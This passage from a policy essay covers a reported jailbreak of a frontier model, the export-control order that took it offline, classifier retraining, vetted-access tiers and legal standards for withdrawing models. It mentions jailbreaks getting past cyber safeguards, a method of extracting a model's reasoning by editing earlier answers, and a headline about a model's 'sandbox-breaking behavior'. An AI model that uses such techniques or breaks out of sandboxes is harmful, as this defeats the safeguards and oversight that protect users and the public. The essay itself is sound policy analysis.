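| July | Opus 5 | Allows searches for flaws in source code; classifiers expected to intervene about 85% less than Fable 5's |
| August | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer fallbacks on biology |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Allows searches for flaws in source code; about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than Fable 5 |
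| October | Opus 5.5 | Allows code review and searches for flaws in the user's own code; may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests |

The July estimate comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. The November figure appears in Pogorelec (2026), *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, along with Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards are as strong as before. The September and November figures don't measure quite the same thing, since one counts interventions per Claude Code session and the other counts blocked requests, but the improvement still seems large. If the two measures were the same, and each figure compared a model with its predecessor, Fable 5.2 would interrupt users about 82% less often than Fable 5 did (0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18).

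Most of Anthropic's improvement in biology came from describing harmless uses more precisely. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier learns from, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. Users can now ask about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists have to apply for access to Mythos through a separate programme.

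In cybersecurity, part of the improvement came from a change of policy. The June dispute centred on a kind of security review that Fable 5 refused to do for Amazon's researchers. Since September, Anthropic has intended to let anyone use its public Fable model, which is more capable, for this kind of review, and it advertises this use.

Anthropic's tests help explain why it drew the line elsewhere. By September, the tests showed that its models differed little in their ability to find flaws. Mythos 5.1 scored 78.7% on Anthropic's test of unguided searching, and Opus 5, which anyone could use, scored 79.4%. The models still differed greatly at writing exploits. Mythos 5.1 produced a working Firefox exploit in 98.0% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Fable 5.1 therefore still blocks exploit writing and break-in tests. It also blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which exist only as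 machine code, because attackers often lack the source code.

The worst effects of the June repair therefore lasted about two months for people who search source code for flaws. According to its system card, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 had, but still more than Opus 5.

### Access for vetted users

People who write exploits or break into systems professionally still need permission from Anthropic. They can get it through the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the cyber safeguards for approved users. The programme originally had one level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers, described in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

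| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

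Moussouris's complaint about Mythos is less true than it was in July, because a volunteer who maintains open-source software can now apply for Defense Access alone, with a photo ID and perhaps a selfie. OpenAI was much stricter when it initially limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

Many people still can't get the access they need. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however good their record. A small testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw. Without either, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work, which rules out one-person firms. Security companies need separate approval to use the models for clients, and can't yet get it for products that let customers write their own prompts.

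Defenders also face barriers unrelated to skill. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to share its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. Members must accept data retention unless they have an exemption. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service can't join yet, because Bedrock doesn't support human review of safety alerts. From 15 December, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and ban long-lived access keys. These requirements are sensible, but the organisations with the weakest security may find them hardest to meet.

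Anthropic also gives some defenders Mythos's results without giving them access to the model. Since August, companies on its Enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos to scan their code and suggest patches (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The user receives a list of flaws and fixes but can't ask Mythos to write an exploit, which is the skill that most separates it from other models. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns. Some risk remains because a report of an unfixed flaw in widely used software would also be useful to an attacker.

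Many volunteer projects cannot get the Enterprise plan. For them, Anthropic set up a fund that will give $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

### Suspending one feature

If a jailbreak depends on a particular feature, the developer can switch off that feature and leave the rest of the model running. Anthropic did something similar in September against people who were copying its models. They had been extracting a model's reasoning by editing its earlier answers in a conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning. Anthropic stopped new accounts from doing this on Fable 5.1, but exempted existing accounts until later models to avoid breaking customers' software.

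That compromise wouldn't suit an emergency, because an attacker with an old account could carry on. The developer would instead have to switch off the feature for everyone, including defenders who rely on it. If the jailbreak needed the model to run code, for example, defenders could still ask for patches but would have to test them elsewhere.

Amazon's technique relied on Fable 5's ability to fix code. To stop it this way, Anthropic would have had to disable that ability, which most programmers would have found little better than losing the model.

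## Who can order a model withdrawn, and by what standard?

A developer can withdraw its own model at any time. The US government had no law written for ordering a model offline, so in June 2026 it used export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive American goods, software and know-how. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls.

### A letter to one company

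The bureau usually publishes lists of controlled items and restricted buyers. It can also privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that certain exports now need a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment. Those letters concerned particular customers, and the department often followed them with a public rule.

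Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, analyses the two legal powers Lutnick cited. One lets the bureau require a licence if an export might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Both apply only to exports, and it is doubtful whether Anthropic exports anything when Fable 5 answers a question.

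### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick's order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Export* covers passing technology or source code (what programmers write) to a foreigner in the country, but not object code (the version a computer runs).

If Anthropic gives a French employee in California access to a model's weights, it has probably released technology. A French customer who types in a question receives only an answer, not the weights or the code. According to the essay in Harvard Law Review, treating that answer as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". In 2016 the bureau explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release.

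Mayer Brown also points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are still on the bureau's website, and companies rely on them. The 2009 opinion, which the law firm Latham & Watkins summarises in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, concluded that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of whatever its customers create with it. That opinion does not fit this case well, because Anthropic supplies the model as well as the computers.

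Congress seems to have thought that the department lacked this power. On 12 January 2026 the House passed a bill to let the department control remote access to items covered by export law (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill was still pending in June. Legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt, so the bill doesn't prove that the department lacked the power, but together with the old opinions it makes the department's position look weak.

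One likely government reply, according to the Harvard essay, is that foreigners could use a model's answers to train a copy, a process called distillation, so access in effect transfers the technology. The essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with a lot of work, and the rule still excludes object code.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers a more promising argument, that a model's answer could contain "technology", which export law defines as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Working attack code might qualify, but an ordinary answer such as a recipe would not. Lutnick's letter, however, restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor writing before the letter became public, thought the department would have to justify a ban on all foreign access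 by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block the dangerous answers.

The jailbreak would matter a great deal to that argument because, if anyone can get past Fable 5's safeguards, any foreign user might be able to obtain attack code. There is little reason to stop foreigners from using the model for ordinary tasks, such as help with a spreadsheet, if the safeguards reliably block controlled information. Amazon's finding supports the department only if the company's researchers obtained controlled information, and nobody has shown publicly that they did.

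The deemed-export rule can also apply to Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig warned companies to look for internal tools that pass requests to Fable 5 automatically, because a foreign employee who used such a tool would be accessing the model indirectly. A bank in New York might therefore need to know the nationality of everyone who uses its coding software.

### What the department had to prove

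The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the bureau require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military-intelligence user or use in a listed country, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule does not define "unacceptable" or set a minimum amount of evidence. The department didn't have to show that a foreign spy had used Fable 5, or even that the jailbreak worked.

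Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. But the firm found no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose. The department could argue that a user in France might pass access on to someone in Russia, but that is possible with almost any online service.

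Applying for a licence would not have helped Anthropic much, because the bureau reviews applications under this rule "with a presumption of denial". That presumption is reasonable for a shipment to Russian military intelligence, but it makes very little sense for a subscription in Denmark.

The 2018 act is more demanding, at least on paper. *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817* lets the department control technologies that several government agencies have first identified together, through a process that includes public comment. The agencies must consider whether other countries are developing the same technology and whether export controls would do much to limit its spread. These questions are close to the one about capability gain. If a Chinese model can do what a jailbroken Fable 5 can, that is relevant evidence under this law, but the rule on military intelligence doesn't require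 anyone to consider it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. According to S&P Global, he said that other departments have to approve decisions on licence applications but not "is informed" letters. That only partly answers the objection, because the process in section 4817 is for deciding which technologies the department may control at all, before it sends any letters.

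Section 4817 also bars the department from using the section to control certain "informational materials", a category that Congress protected on free speech grounds. The section adopts this limit by reference, although the Harvard essay treats export regulations as lacking it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, has argued in court that the limit protects Fable 5 and its answers. No court appears to have decided whether a model's answers are informational materials.

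### Reasons and appeals

As News Times reported, Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. He probably didn't have to give one, because the bureau's rule requires notice of a new licence requirement but no explanation.

A company can get written reasons by appealing. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, it has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau. He may refuse to hold a hearing and need only decide within "a reasonable time", but he must explain his decision in writing. The restriction normally stays in force while he considers the appeal.

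Anthropic would have had to appeal to Kessler against a letter signed by Kessler's boss. The deadline would have been 27 July. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, so negotiating was much faster than an appeal would probably have been.

Export-control decisions are harder to challenge in court than most US agency decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can normally set aside an agency's decision for being arbitrary. The US Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export-control decisions from the act's provisions on judicial review and from its usual rules for making regulations. The National Academies described a similar exemption in the export law of 1979, which they said was the only major export-control statute to have one.

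Challengers therefore mostly have to argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June and, according to The Next Web (2026), wanted a judge to cancel the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a judge may never have to decide whether they were lawful. If a case did go ahead, the government could show the judge classified evidence without the other side seeing it.

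Anthropic had a better chance to test the government's evidence in its separate dispute with the Pentagon. The government had to defend its decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and it submitted the records behind that decision. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls that record "slim." In an export case, a judge might never consider whether the evidence was good.

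### How a recall differs

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model". A recall is a natural comparison, but the legal test is very different. Before the US road safety regulator can order a car recall, it must give the manufacturer a chance to respond and then find a safety defect or a breach of a safety standard. The manufacturer then has to fix the problem for every owner, but it can challenge the order in court.

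An export order restricts who may receive a product, whether or not the product has a defect. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could lawfully have kept Fable 5 running for every American, including criminals, without fixing the jailbreak. Fixing the jailbreak would not automatically have ended the restrictions. A recall for faulty safeguards, by contrast, could not have covered Mythos 5, because Anthropic had deliberately removed that model's cyber safeguards.

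A recall law would also have required officials to say what was wrong with the model. Anthropic could then have argued that a weakness found in every company's models is not a defect, and officials could have replied that such a weakness becomes a defect when the model is unusually dangerous. The two sides had roughly this argument in private on 12 June, but they had no legal standard for settling it.

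### What happened with intrusion software

Katie Moussouris, the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report, had seen export law unintentionally restrict defenders before. In 2013, the roughly forty countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software". They were mainly worried about companies selling surveillance software to repressive governments.

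The controls defined intrusion software, in short, as software designed to evade a computer's monitoring or defeat its protections, and then to extract or change data or make a program run externally supplied instructions. Many exploits fit that description. The controls covered systems for creating and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

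The last item caused much of the trouble. A researcher in Berlin who finds a flaw in an American company's browser might need an export licence to send the company a detailed explanation of how an attacker could get past the browser's protections. The explanation helps the company fix the flaw, but it is also technology for developing intrusion software. Incident responders had the same problem when they shared attack samples with colleagues abroad. In her July post for Luta Security, Moussouris described this kind of sharing as time-sensitive, but a licence can take weeks.

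Wassenaar members carry out their agreements through their own laws. The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in 2015, received many objections from security companies and researchers, and did not adopt it. American negotiators, with Moussouris among their technical experts, went back to the other countries, and in 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. The American version of the controls took effect in 2022.

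Moussouris's other precedent comes from the 1990s limits on exporting strong encryption. Companies shipped browsers abroad with 40-bit keys, and in 1997 a graduate student broke a key of that length in three and a half hours. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but a lot of software kept supporting the weak ciphers. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still trick some browsers and websites into using them.

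### Does the comparison hold for AI models?

The strongest similarity is that both sets of controls restricted knowledge that is useful to defenders and attackers alike. A bug report can help someone write an exploit, and so can a patch from Fable 5. Both sets of controls also interfered with international teams. Under the 2015 draft rule, an American security company with a British engineer in London would probably have needed a licence to send her details of some exploits, and under Lutnick's order it couldn't have given her access to Fable 5.

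In her June post for Luta Security, Moussouris claimed that such controls do "nothing to impede attackers". Her claim is weaker for a hosted model than for an exploit or an encryption program. Those can be copied and emailed, so a licence rule mostly restricts people who obey it. But Anthropic can shut off Fable 5 for everyone at once, which would deprive attackers of a useful tool if no other model could do the same work. She is right about any work that foreign and open-weight models can already do, and she expected many of them to match Fable 5 within months.

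The Wassenaar solution is also hard to transfer. Its members exempted reporting a flaw to whoever can fix it and responding to an attack, which people can usually recognise. But when a user asks a model to "fix this code", the request doesn't show whether the user is doing either. On 26 June, Lutnick instead exempted a list of organisations. A list is easier to enforce, but it leaves out the volunteers and small companies that a general exemption for vulnerability disclosure would protect.

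The two controls differ most in how they came about. The Wassenaar text and the American draft were public, so security researchers could point out the mistake before the United States put the draft into force. They had no such chance in June. But the intrusion-software dispute lasted years, while Anthropic had Fable 5 back online in under three weeks.

### Other powers over a deployed model

Other laws and proposals set quite different tests. The answers in the right-hand column are interpretations, because no court or regulator has ruled on a case like Amazon's.

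| Law or proposal | Test for restricting a model | Is a jailbreak alone enough? |
|---|---|---|
| US "is informed" letter | "Unacceptable risk" of reaching military intelligence in listed countries | Possibly, because officials decide what is unacceptable |
| US Remote Access Security Act (passed by the House) | Use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy | Possibly, if it unlocks a serious capability |
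| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | None; the scheme is voluntary | No |
| EU AI Act | Restriction must be "necessary and appropriate" | Unlikely for a narrow jailbreak, more likely for a universal one |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | None; they concern frameworks, incident reports and audits | No |

The quoted test for the House bill comes from the law firm Baker McKenzie. The bill would settle whether remote access counts, but its test, "could pose a serious risk", is hardly stricter than "unacceptable risk". The bill would make it easier for a government to restrict a jailbroken model lawfully, but the developer would still not know in advance how much danger was too much.

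The June executive order provides for voluntary testing before release but gives officials no new power to take a model down. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process. Developers may reasonably hear that as a threat. The R Street Institute, a think tank, objects in *The Fable Fiasco* that the directive to Anthropic amounted to the compulsory approval scheme the order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary one.

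The European Commission has a clearer power to seek a model's withdrawal. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first evaluate the model with help from independent experts. It can also discuss remedies with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. Lutnick reached a similar settlement with Anthropic, but through private letters.

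The Act requires a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, based on an evaluation, for milder measures to reduce a risk. It does not repeat that condition for withdrawal, though it would be odd if the harsher measure needed less evidence. The Act defines a systemic risk partly as one specific to the abilities of the most capable models. Amazon's finding, as Anthropic describes it, would probably not meet that definition, because Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit demonstration. A universal jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5's exploit-writing skill would be much more likely to meet it. The Commission could also act if the jailbreak showed that a provider had neglected its duty to test the model and reduce such risks.

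The three state laws would apply to a jailbreak only indirectly. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. Its definition of an incident mainly covers actual harm, such as injuries after somebody steals a model's weights, and models that deceive their own developers. A jailbreak that a friendly tester reports fits neither category. But the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, so a company that promised there to fix serious jailbreaks and then ignored one could be fined.

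New York's law will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day and will require yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check how quickly a company handled its jailbreak reports over the year, which would be useful evidence about the company but would come far too late for an emergency.

### What standard should the law set?

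Anthropic wants Congress to create a process for blocking unsafe models that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A few days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if a third-party assessment finds that it presents "unacceptable risks". Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

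The export rule that Lutnick used also contains the word "unacceptable." Amodei's proposal adds an outside assessor and some protection against abuse, which might well have changed the outcome in June. But the assessor would still have to decide how much risk is too much, which is the hardest question. It is also unclear whether the proposal covers a model already on sale, where every day of assessment is another day of possible attacks.

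The security experts' open letter goes further in one respect by asking the government to give developers time to fix a problem. Anthropic took about two weeks to retrain its classifier after Amazon's report, so if the law had given it a month, Fable 5 would not have gone offline. The time allowed has to depend on the danger, because keeping the model online would be a good result if the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, but a terrible one if criminals were already using it to break into hospitals.

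In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the opposite case, that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, a fast and sweeping suspension was the cautious choice: "you stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later". Officials can end an outage the next day, but they can't undo a break-in at a payment system. They may also have good reason to keep their evidence secret, because attackers could learn a working jailbreak from a public hearing, and evidence about foreign spies could expose the people who supplied it.

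This is a good argument for acting before the evidence is complete, but not for skipping a later review of the technical merits. Lutnick's order was to last "until further notice", and export law set no deadline for him to justify it to anyone outside his department.

In urgent cases, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A similar limit on emergency orders against AI models would have given officials until 26 June to produce their evidence. A judge, or a panel of experts with security clearance, could have examined the secret parts in private. Export law already allows judges to review classified evidence in private, so secrecy alone is not a reason to avoid review.

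The reviewer would need criteria for judging the evidence. Four House members, two from each party, came close to listing them in the questions they sent Lutnick on 18 June (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the risk and the technical tests behind it. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all by the same standard. Finally, they asked whether the developer had received the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the restrictions lifted.

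Lutnick's later letters did little to answer these questions. On 26 June he wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). When he lifted all the controls four days later, he referred to the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" suggests that the risks had fallen, but he did not explain by how much, or what level of risk would have been acceptable on 12 June.

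The department could fix some of this without waiting for Congress. Just Security suggests that the department publish guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it and whether other models are likely to face the same restrictions. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category on the public control list, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. With such thresholds, a company could tell before launch whether its model was at risk of an order. They would need to cover safeguards as well as raw ability to be of much use in judging a jailbreak. Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases. He also told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".
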